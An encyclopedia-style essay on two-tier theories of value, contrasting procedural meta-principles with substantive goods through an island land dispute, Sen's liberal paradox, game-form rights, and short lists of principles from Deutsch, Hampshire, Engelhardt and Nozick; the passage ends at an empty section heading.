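# Two-tier structures of value: procedural principles and the goods pursued within them

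## What a two-tier structure of values is

A two-tier structure of values is a theory of value that separates the things people value from the principles about how they may pursue them. The upper tier is a small set of principles, such as keeping agreements and hearing the other side before deciding. The lower tier is everything that people pursue, trade and argue about within those principles, including wilderness, piety, pleasure and knowledge. The idea has no single founding text, but parts of it appear, mostly under other names, in moral philosophy, legal theory, political economy and social choice theory (the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision).

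### An island with 100 plots

Suppose an island has 100 plots of common land and two communities, one that wants the plots wild and another that wants to farm them.

Part of this quarrel is about goods. Members of the first community think an unbroken forest is worth having even if nobody ever walks in it. Members of the second think it a waste to leave land idle when it could feed people. The two communities could agree on every relevant fact, such as how much grain the land would yield and which birds would leave, and still disagree.

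The islanders also disagree about how to settle the matter. Some want every adult to vote, while others want each community to send a delegate to bargain. They may differ over whether a bare majority is enough to plough land that would take centuries to recover, whether the farmers may start clearing before there is a decision, and whether the losers can reopen the question next year. An islander can answer all these questions without saying whether forest or grain is better. Two farmers who both want all 100 plots can disagree about whether to hold a vote, and a farmer and a forest-lover can both accept a secret ballot.

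The procedure makes a large difference to the result. If the islanders vote on the 100 plots as a single block, the larger community gets everything. If the communities take turns picking plots, each gets 50. If any change needs everyone's consent, the land stays as it is. Writers in public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, hold that the same people with the same goals can reach very different outcomes under different rules, according to an overview on Econlib. Islanders therefore have a motive to favour whichever procedure will deliver the land use they want, and some of their apparent disagreement about procedure will really be about goods.

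Wilderness and a farming way of life are substantive goods, meaning things people value for what they are. "Hear both communities before deciding about the land" is a meta-principle, meaning a principle of the upper tier. An islander who accepts it may work as hard as she likes to protect the forest by arguing, trading or canvassing for votes, but she may not shut the farmers out of the meeting, and the forest's great value does not by itself excuse doing so.

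### The comparison with games

Meta-principles seem to relate to goods much as the rules of chess relate to the players' choices of move. The rules fix how a bishop moves, and the players decide where to move it. Both philosophers and economists have used this comparison.

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) defends utilitarianism, the view that consequences for general welfare justify acts or institutions, against the objection that it would license punishing the innocent. He distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. A practice, in his sense, is any activity structured by a system of rules that defines offices, moves, penalties and the like. If a son asks why J is in jail, his father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father talks about protecting the public.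 The first answer suits a judge, who looks back at what J did, and the second suits a legislator, who looks forward to consequences. The judge has no authority to jail an innocent man because some good would come of it.

Rawls thought philosophers missed this because they pictured all rules as summaries of past experience. A summary rule is a generalization about what has usually turned out best, so anyone may drop it in an unusual case. The rules of a practice, however, come before the cases. A person alone in a field can throw a ball or swing a bat, but cannot steal a base or strike out, since those acts exist only within baseball. A batter who asks for four strikes because four would be best on this occasion is either joking or doesn't understand what he is doing. He can campaign to change the rules of baseball, but he is then acting as a reformer rather than a player.

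On the island, a farmer who loses a majority vote and then argues that it shouldn't count because the soil is too good is asking for an exception to the rule, like a batter asking for a fourth strike. But the farmer can properly propose, before the next vote, that such decisions require a two-thirds majority.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan draw a similar distinction in politics, between choosing rules and choosing within them. Card players do the first when they choose between stud and draw poker, and a player who then folds does the second. In *Rules and Justice*, Brennan and Buchanan apply the distinction to fairness. If the judges of a race give first prize to the runner who came fourth, they treat the fastest runner unjustly, and we can see this without having a view on whether races are a good way to hand out prizes. Brennan and Buchanan think people must settle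 separately whether the rules themselves are just, under more abstract rules for choosing rules.

The comparison has limits. In his last footnote, Rawls warned that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life, and that his account fits legal argument better than the more complex sort of moral argument. This matters for the upper tier because only some of the actions it governs depend on rules to exist. Casting a vote does, like stealing a base, since there are no votes without voting rules. But people can listen to an opponent, or refuse to, without any such rules. A person who breaks the rule "hear the other side" has therefore not shown that she misunderstands the practice she is in, and persuading her to follow the rule will require reasons for it.

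Games also differ from societies in that players choose to join. On Brennan and Buchanan's account, a stranger who asks for a seat at a poker table has tacitly promised to follow its rules. They extend this to free immigrants and to officials, but hesitate over ordinary citizens, for whom society may be the "only game in town". They argue instead that people who have long relied on a rule do not deserve the harm they suffer when someone breaks it. That seems right, but it gives the islanders much more reason to respect an old rule than to think it a good one. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, likewise accepts that nobody literally enters society voluntarily, since each person is born into some position in it. He turns to the principles that free and equal people would agree to in fair circumstances. Brennan and Buchanan are doubtful about such hypothetical agreements, because it is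 unclear how promises can bind people who never made them.

People may be no more able to leave the upper tier than to join it. R. M. Hare had treated promising as an institution that people could decline to take part in, much as they might decline to play poker. In *The Game Game* (1974), the philosopher Mary Midgley replied that without promising there would be no other games to choose from. Someone who agrees to play cricket, for example, has already undertaken not to stomp off when the bowler gets him out. Her best case of a nearly promiseless society was the Dobu, whom the anthropologist Ruth Benedict described as making a virtue of treachery. Even there, a successful cheat admitted that he had to be honest in the end, or nobody would trade with him again. This is one ethnography, and it supports the need for a good deal of promise-keeping more than any exact rule about promises. It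 is still a difficulty for the view that the upper tier is a set of rules a community could replace whenever it liked.

The island also lacks an agreed idea of winning. Both chess players want checkmate, which the rules define, but no voting rule defines what it would mean for the island to do well, and the two communities disagree about exactly that. Traffic is a closer parallel. Drivers have different destinations and nobody wins, so people judge a rule of the road by whether it lets all drivers get where they are going. The island's problem is still harder, because one driver's arrival seldom prevents another's, whereas a plot that is farmed is no longer wild.

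### What makes a norm procedural

Most meta-principles are, roughly, about procedure. *The Procedure of Morality* (Herstein and Malcai 2024) gives the most exact account of what that means and sets three conditions for a procedural norm.

1. It is second-order, meaning that it is a norm about other norms. A sentence that states it will contain one normative term within the scope of another, as in "the islanders *ought* to hear both communities before deciding what they *ought* to do with the land".
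2. It concerns how people engage with those other norms: how they deliberate on them, apply them, or make and change them.
3. It is neutral about the outcome. It may affect the result, but only indirectly, by way of the process.

The standard of proof in criminal trials meets all three conditions. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt may well lead a court to acquit more people, but it does not bear directly on whether a particular defendant should go free. The norm "it is wrong to punish someone for a permissible act" is second-order but not procedural, because it directly condemns an outcome. A parent's rule that a child should bathe, put on pyjamas and then brush her teeth prescribes a procedure, but it fails because it is not about another norm. None of the three conditions requires an institution, so morality's lack of courts and legislatures does not rule out moral norms that are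 procedural.

On the island, "hear both communities first" meets Herstein and Malcai's definition, but "give each community 50 plots" does not, however fair the split may be. "Take turns picking plots" is harder to classify. If the islanders are trying to work out what they ought to do with the land, it is a norm about how to reach that judgement. If they are only bargaining over what each side wants, there may be no other norm for it to be about. Because the upper tier constrains the pursuit of goods as well as the handling of norms, it seems best to treat the definition as covering the central cases and to expect some meta-principles to fall outside it.

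Herstein and Malcai's definition also leaves open how much weight a procedural norm carries. In one of their examples, a hospital administrator ought to settle ethical questions by following an ethics committee, but the committee approves a clinical trial that is wrong. They hold that the administrator has real reasons both to follow the committee and to stop the trial, and that neither automatically defeats the other. A two-tier theorist who says that the upper tier always takes priority therefore needs a separate argument for that claim.

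### General rules and larger communities

Tiers suggest a hierarchy, and Bostrom (2022), in a set of draft notes titled *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, conjectures that morality has one in two senses. First, it combines general principles with more specific rules, which may or may not follow from the principles. He calls this sense "relatively trivial". The sense he thinks important is that communities and their norms are nested within larger communities and theirs. A family or a profession has its own norms, for example, and its members are also subject to those of a civilisation or of humanity as a whole.

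The two tiers do not quite match the distinction between general and specific values. "Wilderness matters" concerns a good but is as general as the procedural principle "hear the other side", and "each speaker gets ten minutes" is procedural but very specific. The size of the community that holds a value does not determine its tier either. The whole island might share a norm about a good, such as keeping a day of rest, while a single family might have a rule about taking turns to speak.

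Nesting does help explain how an upper tier could arise. Bostrom imagines two communities, each holding that everyone should favor only that community's members. He suggests that if they have to deal with each other often, they could try to develop norms to govern both communities, or at least their interactions. Norms that govern only interactions are close to what the islanders need, because they let each community keep its own view of the land. Bostrom also points out that a group may have a norm of shaming anyone who questions its existing norms. That norm is procedural, since it governs how people may dispute other norms, but few would want it in the upper tier. So being procedural is not enough to qualify a principle for that tier.

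### Metaethics, two-level utilitarianism and higher pleasures

A meta-principle is a moral claim about conduct. Despite the prefix, it is not a claim in metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Two islanders can both accept that the farmers deserve a hearing even if one believes that the value of wilderness is a fact about the universe and the other believes that it is a projection of human feeling. Some metaethical theories do make moral truth depend on a procedure, such as what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Herstein and Malcai take no side on these theories, and their account of procedural norms is compatible with accepting or rejecting them.

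Hare's two-level utilitarianism, which he set out most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), looks more like a two-tier structure, but both its levels serve the single aim of best satisfying everyone's preferences. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned in their upbringing. At the critical level, they work out which acts or principles would best serve that aim. They need the intuitive level because they are short of time, information and impartiality. That level could include both "hear the other side" and "do not be cruel to animals", although only the first is about procedure. Rawls noted that if rules were only summaries of what usually works best, a society of flawless utilitarians would have no rules. But if the islanders reasoned perfectly and still valued different things, they would still have no agreed way to divide their 100 plots.

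In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body in quality, and his test was the preference of people who know both. His ranking belongs entirely in the lower tier because it is a ranking of goods. A meta-principle is "upper" only in the sense that it limits how people may pursue goods. A forest-lover may care far more about the forest than about any rule of debate and still think she has no right to silence the farmers. She also doesn't have to rank the two ways of life to accept the rule. Rawls derives his principles of justice from an initial situation in which the parties count as equals and "systems of ends are not ranked in value".

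## Four ways a principle can constrain the pursuit of goods

A meta-principle can limit the pursuit of goods in four ways. It can remove some options (a filter or side constraint), outrank every good (lexical priority), govern how people act (an adverbial rule), or determine who may choose what (a game form). Philosophers and economists have mostly studied these mechanisms separately. A principle such as "hear the other side" can lead to different results under each, so a two-tier theory is incomplete without an account of how its principles constrain the pursuit of goods.

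### Filters and side constraints

A filter discards every option outside a set C of acceptable ones, then returns the option x in C with the highest v(x), where v measures how good an option is. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, a paper about governing AI systems, use this model to relate norms to values. They hold that conduct either complies with a norm or violates it, but can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. For an agent with no norms, C contains every option. An agent with no values has nothing to maximise and may do anything in C.

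Suppose the islanders treat "hear both communities before deciding" as a filter. Each option is then a plan that includes both a division of the land and a procedure for choosing it. The islanders reject any plan that skips the hearing, however much forest it would save. They also need a policy on matters that no rule mentions, such as draining the marsh. Sileno and Zurek distinguish a permissive default, under which everything not forbidden is acceptable, from a restrictive one, under which people may do only what some rule expressly permits or requires.

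In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights filter each person's own actions. He called such rights side constraints and contrasted them with the goal of minimising the total number of rights violations. If punishing an innocent man would calm a mob that would otherwise violate many people's rights, someone with that goal would have reason to punish him, but someone who treats his right as a side constraint would not do it. Similarly, foresters who hold "hear the other side" as a side constraint may not silence one farmer, even to stop the farmers from silencing ten foresters. Nozick left open whether side constraints still bind when keeping to them would lead to catastrophe.

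A filter fails when C is empty. Suppose the two communities have agreed to settle the land question by 1 March, but a storm keeps the farmers' delegates away until 2 March. Waiting for them would violate "keep agreements", and deciding without them would violate "hear the other side", so no plan is left. Sileno and Zurek model this kind of conflict as an empty intersection between two acceptable regions. They let the agent's values help determine which norm to override, for example by allowing an override only when the benefit exceeds some threshold. This is awkward for a two-tier theory, because the islanders would be using the value of forest and grain to decide which meta-principle to break. A fixed order of priority among the meta-principles would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to justify the order.

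A filter also needs a single v, but the island has two. After the filter removes the plans without a hearing, the foresters still want 100 wild plots and the farmers still want none.

### Lexical priority

Lexical priority works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. It requires a measure p of how well each option satisfies the principle, in addition to the measure v of goods. Option x ranks above option y if p(x) > p(y), or if p(x) = p(y) and v(x) > v(y). Rawls ordered his principles of justice this way in *A Theory of Justice*. The basic liberties come first, so a society may not give up some of them in return for higher incomes.

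If compliance is all-or-nothing and at least one option complies, lexical priority and a filter give the same result. If no option complies, a filter leaves no options, but a lexical ranking can still identify the one with the least serious breach, provided p measures how serious breaches are. During the storm, for example, the islanders could choose the plan under which they hear the most delegates.

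The drawback is that a trivial breach outweighs any good. Suppose the island's rule requires seven days' notice of a hearing, and a clerk delivers one farm's notice an hour late. A plan from that hearing that would feed everyone and save the oldest trees ranks below a plan that would do neither but came from an earlier hearing with perfect notice.

Matters get worse if compliance has no upper limit. If the islanders rank plans first by how fully they have heard everyone, another hour of testimony always counts as an improvement, and they never compare land uses. Rawls wrote that the later principles in a lexical order never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that people can fulfil, and he thought such an order was generally only an approximation. "Give each community two hours to speak" is therefore a better candidate for lexical priority than "hear the other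 side as fully as possible".

People can also hold lexical preferences about procedures. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, describes a man who prefers any outcome in a society where people choose their own religion to any outcome in a society that chooses one religion for everybody. He compares outcomes only when they arise under the same system of rights.

### Adverbial rules

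In *On Human Conduct* (1975), the philosopher Michael Oakeshott compared laws to adverbs. Even a criminal law, he argued, forbids killing "murderously" or lighting fires "arsonically", rather than killing or lighting fires as such. He contrasted people who associate to pursue a common purpose, as in a business, with people who share only adverbial conditions on whatever each chooses to do.

An adverbial rule evaluates how, and often why, someone performed an action, and does not rank outcomes. On the island, "campaign honestly" leaves open all 101 ways of dividing the land, from no wild plots to 100. A farmer may try to get every plot ploughed and a forester may try to stop her, as long as neither lies. By contrast, a filter such as "leave at least 20 plots wild" removes 20 of the 101 divisions. Of the four mechanisms, adverbial rules seem closest to the ordinary idea of a principle about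 how people may pursue their values.

To tell whether a rule is adverbial in the relevant sense, it seems better to check whether people with different aims can still pursue them under the rule than to rely on its grammar. "Farm without felling trees" has an adverbial form, but on a fully wooded island it bans farming. A few aims will fail any such check because they consist in acting in the forbidden way. For instance, someone who wants to humiliate the other community cannot do so respectfully.

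Adverbial rules are also hard to apply when the verdict depends on motives that observers cannot see. They may leave the original question unanswered, since both communities can campaign with perfect honesty and still not reach a decision about the land.

### Game forms

A game form produces a decision. It specifies the players, the strategies available to each, the possible outcomes, and a function that assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies. It does not include the players' preferences, and adding them turns it into a game.

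In one of Suzumura's examples, a host may or may not invite a guest to a party, and an invited guest may accept or decline. The game form can exclude forcing one's way in at gunpoint from the guest's admissible strategies, or it can include that strategy and assign it an outcome in which the guest goes to prison. Either way, the rights of host and guest consist in which strategies are admissible and what outcomes follow from them. Whether a game form describes rights depends on how it is interpreted, since a feud between two mafia families is also a game form, but nobody has a right to the murder and arson among its strategies.

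The island's possible procedures are game forms too. If the communities take turns picking plots, the two communities are the players, their strategies are plans for what to pick at each turn, and the outcome function gives each community the plots it picked. The islanders don't need a common measure of forest and grain, as long as they accept whatever division their choices produce.

But they may produce a division that both communities like less than another. Economists came to this problem through a paradox about rights, which they first stated without game forms.

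### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed that a society cannot always respect both individual liberty and unanimous preference. He used the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers x to y, society should not choose y when x is available. To represent liberty, he supposed that each person has some private matters, such as the colour of their bedroom walls. A person is *decisive* over two social states if, whenever they prefer one, society may not choose the other while the preferred state is available. The two states should differ only in that person's private affairs. Sen's condition of minimal liberty requires only that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of states.

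His example has a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. There are three possible states, in which a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or no one does.

- The prude most wants nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. His ranking is: nobody reads, prude reads, lewd reads.
- The lewd man would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy the prude's having to read it even more. His ranking is: prude reads, lewd reads, nobody reads.

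Whether to read a book is a private matter, so each of the two men, the prude and the lewd man, is decisive between reading it himself and nobody's reading it. The paradox then follows in three steps.

1. The prude prefers that nobody reads it to reading it himself. By his right, society may not choose "prude reads".
2. The lewd man prefers reading it himself to nobody's reading it. By his right, society may not choose "nobody reads".
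3. Both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, society may not choose "lewd reads".

No option is left. The social ranking is circular, because "nobody reads" beats "prude reads", which beats "lewd reads", which beats "nobody reads".

The result also holds when there is more than one copy of the book, and when the two rights have no option in common. Suppose Ann is decisive over x and y, and Bob over z and w. Ann ranks the options w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and Bob ranks them y, z, w, x. Ann's right makes x beat y, and Bob's makes z beat w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the Pareto principle makes w beat x and y beat z. This forms a circle in which w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Adding other people doesn't break the circle if they too prefer w to x and y to z. If Ann and Bob are both decisive over the same pair, a conflict arises whenever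 they disagree about it. Hence no rule for social choice that works for all possible preferences can satisfy both the Pareto principle and minimal liberty.

Each of Sen's two rights is a filter that depends on someone's preferences, and so is the Pareto principle. His theorem therefore describes one way C can be empty. This is a serious problem for two-tier theories because the Pareto principle seems to concede so little to the lower tier. The principle applies only where everyone agrees, and it requires no comparison of one person's goods with another's.

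### The reply that rights are game forms

Nozick replied in 1974 that Sen had misdescribed rights. If Nozick has a right to choose between living in Massachusetts and living in New York, and he chooses Massachusetts, society can no longer choose an outcome in which he lives in New York. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society may then rank the possibilities that remain. Rights are therefore "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise them together. This too is a kind of filter, but what it removes depends on people's actual choices, not on their preferences between whole states of society.

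The economist Robert Sugden later made this idea explicit using game forms, and Suzumura developed it in a 1992 paper with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, *Individual Rights Revisited*. Their main argument is a counterexample with characters from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Their preferences, from best to worst, are as follows.

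| | Conformist | Nonconformist |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | both in white | conformist in blue, nonconformist in white |
| 2nd | both in blue | conformist in white, nonconformist in blue |
| 3rd | conformist in blue, nonconformist in white | both in white |
| 4th | conformist in white, nonconformist in blue | both in blue |

Neither man knows the other's preferences or choice, and each chooses the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. The conformist wears blue because white risks his fourth-ranked outcome, and the nonconformist wears white because blue risks his. The conformist would rather they both wore white, a state that differs from the actual one only in the colour of his own shirt. If he is decisive over that pair of states, society has violated his right. But he chose his shirt freely and nobody interfered, so it is hard to see what the violation could be. The three economists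 show that suitable preferences would create the same difficulty for any other pair.

Making the rights more generous doesn't help. If the conformist is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in his own shirt, society can't choose either state in which the shirts don't match. That guarantees that he matches the other man, when he was only supposed to get a choice of shirt. If the nonconformist gets the same rights, all four states violate somebody's right. This is Gibbard's paradox, and it arises without the Pareto principle. The paradox disappears when rights are represented as game forms, because any pair of choices produces an outcome and leaves both men's rights intact.

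The counterexample seems convincing for rights to act, and it doesn't depend on the men's caution. With the same preferences and options, both would have worn white if each had chosen the shirt that could lead to his favourite outcome. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, conclude that a function from preferences and available states to social choices describes such rights poorly.

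Some rights give their holder no choice, and these are even harder to define in terms of preferences. A state violates a Hindu's right not to be persecuted for his religion even if it executes him because he wants to be a martyr. In a game form, this right is a restriction on what the state may do.

Pattanaik and Xu also find that the game-form account has trouble representing protection against retaliation, which they think is included to some degree in nearly all rights to do something. An employee's right to practise any religion, for example, does not stop her employer from dismissing her, but it does stop him from dismissing her *because* she is a Muslim. The action may look the same in both cases, so a game form that lists only actions and outcomes cannot distinguish them. An adverbial rule is better suited because it can refer to the employer's reasons. A plausible upper tier may therefore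 need both, with a game form to assign the choices and adverbial rules to govern how people treat one another for making them.

### The inefficiency that remains

Redefining rights does not reconcile them with unanimous preference. Suzumura shows this with an example in which the prude and the lewd man each have a copy of the novel and each decides whether to read it. The table shows how each man ranks the four possible outcomes.

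| | Lewd man reads | Lewd man does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | prude's 4th, lewd man's 1st | 2nd for both |
| **Prude does not read** | 3rd for both | prude's 1st, lewd man's 4th |

Whatever the other does, the prude does better by not reading and the lewd man does better by reading. So the lewd man reads and the prude does not, which is third best for both. Each would prefer that the prude read and the lewd man abstain. Neither has broken a rule or made a mistake, and neither can get a better outcome by acting alone.

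This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose what is best for themselves and end up with a result that both like less than another available one. Ben Fine had identified Sen's example as one by 1975. Saari and Petron (2019) read the circle in Sen's proof as a sign that some people's choices are making others worse off. One of their remedies is to let a person be decisive only where the choice does not seriously harm others. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, work out conditions under which a game form of rights will clash with the Pareto principle, for several definitions of equilibrium. The defenders of game forms had not claimed that their approach would avoid this clash. Suzumura holds that Sen's problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

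The island can have the same problem even if its communities, unlike the prude and the lewd man, are not busybodies. Suppose each community has the right to decide the use of 50 plots. The foresters' plots happen to have the best soil, and the farmers' plots have the oldest trees. The foresters leave their rich soil unploughed, and the farmers cut down the ancient forest. Both communities would have preferred grain on the good soil and the old trees left standing, but they will not get this unless they strike a bargain that both can rely on.

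This outcome can occur even when everyone supports the rights. Suzumura pairs his lexical believer in religious freedom with a man who cares only about outcomes, and has them compare two systems of rights. Both systems let each man decide whether to read a certain book. Under one, each man also chooses his own religion, while under the other society chooses one religion for both. Both men prefer the freer system, the believer on principle and the other man because he likes the result, so they adopt it unanimously. The man who cares only about outcomes then reads the book and the believer doesn't, although both would rather the believer read it and the other man didn't.

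### Sen's answer

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. He was arguing against welfarism, the view that people's levels of welfare are all that matters in judging social states. In a 1976 paper, *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights*, he distinguished between having a preference and wanting it to count in a social decision. The prude prefers reading the book himself to having the lewd man read it, but if he respects the lewd man's liberty, he may not want that preference to count.

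Suzumura formalizes this proposal by extending everyone's preferences over their own protected pairs to a complete ranking of social states. A *liberal*, in the technical sense, asks society to count only those of his preferences that agree with such a ranking. In the one-copy case, the lewd man's protected preference puts "lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and the prude's puts "nobody reads" above "prude reads". The complete ranking therefore has "lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "prude reads" last. A liberal prude keeps his preference for not reading the book, since that is his own business, but withdraws his preference for reading it in the lewd man's place. Society then no longer counts a unanimous preference for "prude reads" over "lewd reads", so it may choose "lewd reads".

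Sen proved that if at least one person is a liberal, some rule for social choice respects both the rights and the restricted Pareto principle, whatever preferences people have. One liberal is enough because the Pareto principle requires everyone's agreement. The proof assumes that the rights do not already conflict with one another, as they do in Gibbard's paradox.

In the Chatterley example, Sen's solution leads to the same result as free choice under a game form, since the lewd man reads the book in both cases. Sen adds a reason not to regard this as a failure, which is persuasive when the preferences are about how someone else should live. The reason is much weaker on the island, where each community wants to exchange the uses of their plots because it cares about trees or grain, and neither would gain from asking society to ignore that wish. Sen can accept this, since he objected to applying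 the Pareto principle without regard to the motives behind people's preferences. But then the upper tier must sometimes consider why people want what they want.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura had set aside the question of how a society decides which strategies are admissible. In a 1992 reply to the game-form account, Sen also argued that everything depends on that question, and that we "must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" (quoted in Suzumura and Yoshihara 2006, *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*).

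An example from Suzumura and Yoshihara supports Sen here. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The smoker would most like to smoke alone, but would rather smoke with the other passenger there than not smoke. The non-smoker would most like clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the railway company lets the smoker smoke freely, he smokes and the other passenger leaves. If he needs the other passenger's permission, he doesn't smoke. Both rules are valid game forms, and the passengers and their preferences are the same under each. To choose between the rules, the company has to consider how smoke affects a person who must breathe it and what a person who wants to smoke loses by abstaining.

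## Short lists of principles that have been proposed

The railway company can't choose between its two smoking rules without some principle about what passengers may do to one another. Writers who have proposed such principles for whole societies have mostly kept their lists short, because people who disagree about goods seem more likely to agree on one rule than on twenty. Some lists protect criticism, others protect consent, and the longest also require that people have enough to live on.

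### Rules that protect criticism

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch suggested that a single rule might be enough. He asked whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" is the only moral imperative, and whether all other moral truths follow from it (quoted on the site Quotewise). In the podcast episode *Ep 261 Objective Morality II*, Hall, an admirer of Deutsch, turns the question into a command and credits him with a new basis for morality.

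The rule fits Deutsch's view of evil. Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* quotes him as saying that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge" and that only the laws of physics limit how much knowledge people can create. If so, a society can eventually end any evil unless it loses the ability to find and fix its errors, which would leave it stuck with the ones it has. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch contrasts Athens, where criticism flourished, with Sparta, which suppressed change.

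Deutsch took much of this from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper treated the methods of science as conventions, comparable to the rules of chess. One is that a scientist who decides that some statement needs no further testing is no longer doing science. Another is that scientists may not drop a hypothesis that has survived testing without a good reason, such as a better-testable replacement. Popper chose these rules by a further rule, that none of them may protect a scientific statement from falsification.

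Deutsch's imperative extends this from scientific statements to everything people do, which needs more argument than Popper's rules did. A scientist can abandon a refuted theory with little harm, but a mistaken policy may kill people before anyone corrects it. It is also hard to see how every other moral truth could follow from the imperative, since someone who torments a cat in private does wrong but leaves everybody's means of correcting mistakes intact.

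The philosopher Stuart Hampshire also made criticism central, but he was concerned with conflict rather than knowledge. In *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) argued that people's conceptions of the good will always clash, so justice cannot consist in harmony. Views about the just distribution of wealth or the just punishment for a crime vary with moral outlook, but he thought that fairness in procedure does not. He summed up procedural fairness in the legal maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side".

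Hampshire gave two necessary conditions for a just procedure. Each side must be able to put its case, and there must be an institution, such as a court or an assembly, with recognised rules for arguing it. He left the details to local history. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy was more specific, and drew up rules of discourse about who may speak and what they may question. Even a duel, unlike an ambush, can be fair in Hampshire's sense, because its rituals give both men an equal chance. Hampshire wanted to give people who will never agree an alternative to force and domination.

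Hampshire's principle does not specify how much hearing is enough. When Sheehy raised this problem in the interview *Sir Stuart Hampshire*, Hampshire conceded that "a lot more needs to be said on that". For example, an island council that had already decided to fell its trees could listen politely to the foresters for two hours and then go ahead as planned.

### Rules that protect consent

H. Tristram Engelhardt, a philosopher and physician, wanted an ethics for hospitals whose patients and doctors hold incompatible moral views. In *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986), he called such people moral strangers. They share no morality and, as *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers* (2024) explains, acknowledge no common moral authority. Engelhardt believed that the Enlightenment had failed to establish a detailed morality by reason alone, so moral strangers can have only the authority over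 one another that they grant each other.

Under Engelhardt's principle of permission, a person may not do to others what they have not agreed to, and must do for them what he has contracted to do. Carrera notes that other principles, such as beneficence and justice, belong to particular communities. The principle of permission protects persons who can give or refuse permission, so infants and animals depend largely on other people's kindness. Wear, in *The foundations of secular bioethics*, calls the result a "bare-bones sort of ethics" and asks whether it is really as impoverished as Engelhardt thought.

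The principle of permission needs a separate theory of who starts with which rights, because people must know who is entitled to give permission before anyone can ask for it. The two smoking rules differ on who that is. The same question arises about the island's common land. If the farmers need the foresters' permission to plough, the land stays wild, but if each islander may plough freely, the foresters have to persuade the farmers to stop.

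Robert Nozick returned to rights in *Invariances* (2001), his last book, where he divided ethics into four layers. Bates (2011), in *How can we encourage ethics of caring*, summarises them as follows:

1. **Respect:** respecting other people's lives and property.
2. **Responsiveness:** acting in response to the inherent value of others, supporting it and helping it to flourish.
3. **Caring:** an attitude that ranges from concern and tenderness to love for all people, and perhaps for all living creatures.
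4. **Light:** being "a vessel and vehicle of truth, beauty, goodness and holiness".

People who pursue a higher layer should violate the lower ones as little as possible, and preferably not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that respect consists of negative rights, which are rights against interference rather than rights to help. The Mises Review's *A Substitute for Knowing* (2001) quotes Nozick's description of respect, which covers the life and autonomy of other adults and forbids murder and enslavement.

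Nozick wanted every society to enforce respect and nothing more. He left the other layers of ethics to each person's "own individual choice and development", in a passage quoted by Sanchez (2011) in *A Postscript on Nozick*. His purpose was partly to explain what ethics is for. He thought it evolved because it helps people cooperate to mutual benefit, and respect is the layer that makes such cooperation possible.

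The Mises Review objects that this limit on enforcement has no clear place among the four layers. If it is only Nozick's personal ideal, a society that taxes people to fund charity breaks no rule. The best reply seems to be one Nozick gave in *Robert Nozick's Final Interview* (Sanchez 2001), that a society which enforces more than respect interferes with people's voluntary choices and so fails to respect them. The limit would then be part of respect itself. But this works only if respect outranks caring, and Nozick admitted in the same interview that people disagree about that. He theorized that everyone wants to enforce whatever they consider most important, so a defender of the welfare state can make the same kind of argument for enforcing aid.

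*Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, proposes voluntary cooperation as a principle meant to work even among very different minds. Its first chapter, *Meet the Players*, describes civilisation as an inherited game whose players have diverse values, which may drift further apart as AI systems and software copies of human brains join in. Under the principle, players should make only those changes that all of them would accept, and they must be free not to cooperate at all.

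Duettmann, Miller and Peterson explain why it is not enough for total gains to exceed total losses. If Alice plans a change that helps her more than it hurts Bob, Bob will resist. Alice will expect his resistance, Bob will expect her to prepare for it, and each will have a reason to strike first. Voluntary cooperation avoids this and doesn't require anyone to compare Alice's gains with Bob's. The players need only see what others choose, so anything that pursues goals and acts as though it makes choices can count as a player.

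The chapter links voluntary cooperation closely to Pareto improvements, meaning changes that someone prefers and nobody disprefers. But voluntary choices can miss such improvements. The prude and the lewd man, each with his own copy of the novel, acted freely and reached a result that both liked less than another. *Meet the Players* recommends better tools for making deals in these cases, such as an escrow account that pays a seller only on proof of delivery. A reader of the chapter raised a different problem, using a game in which one player proposes how to split ten tokens and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A split of nine to one is better for both than nothing, but a second player who always accepts it will never get a better offer.

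### Lists with more moral content

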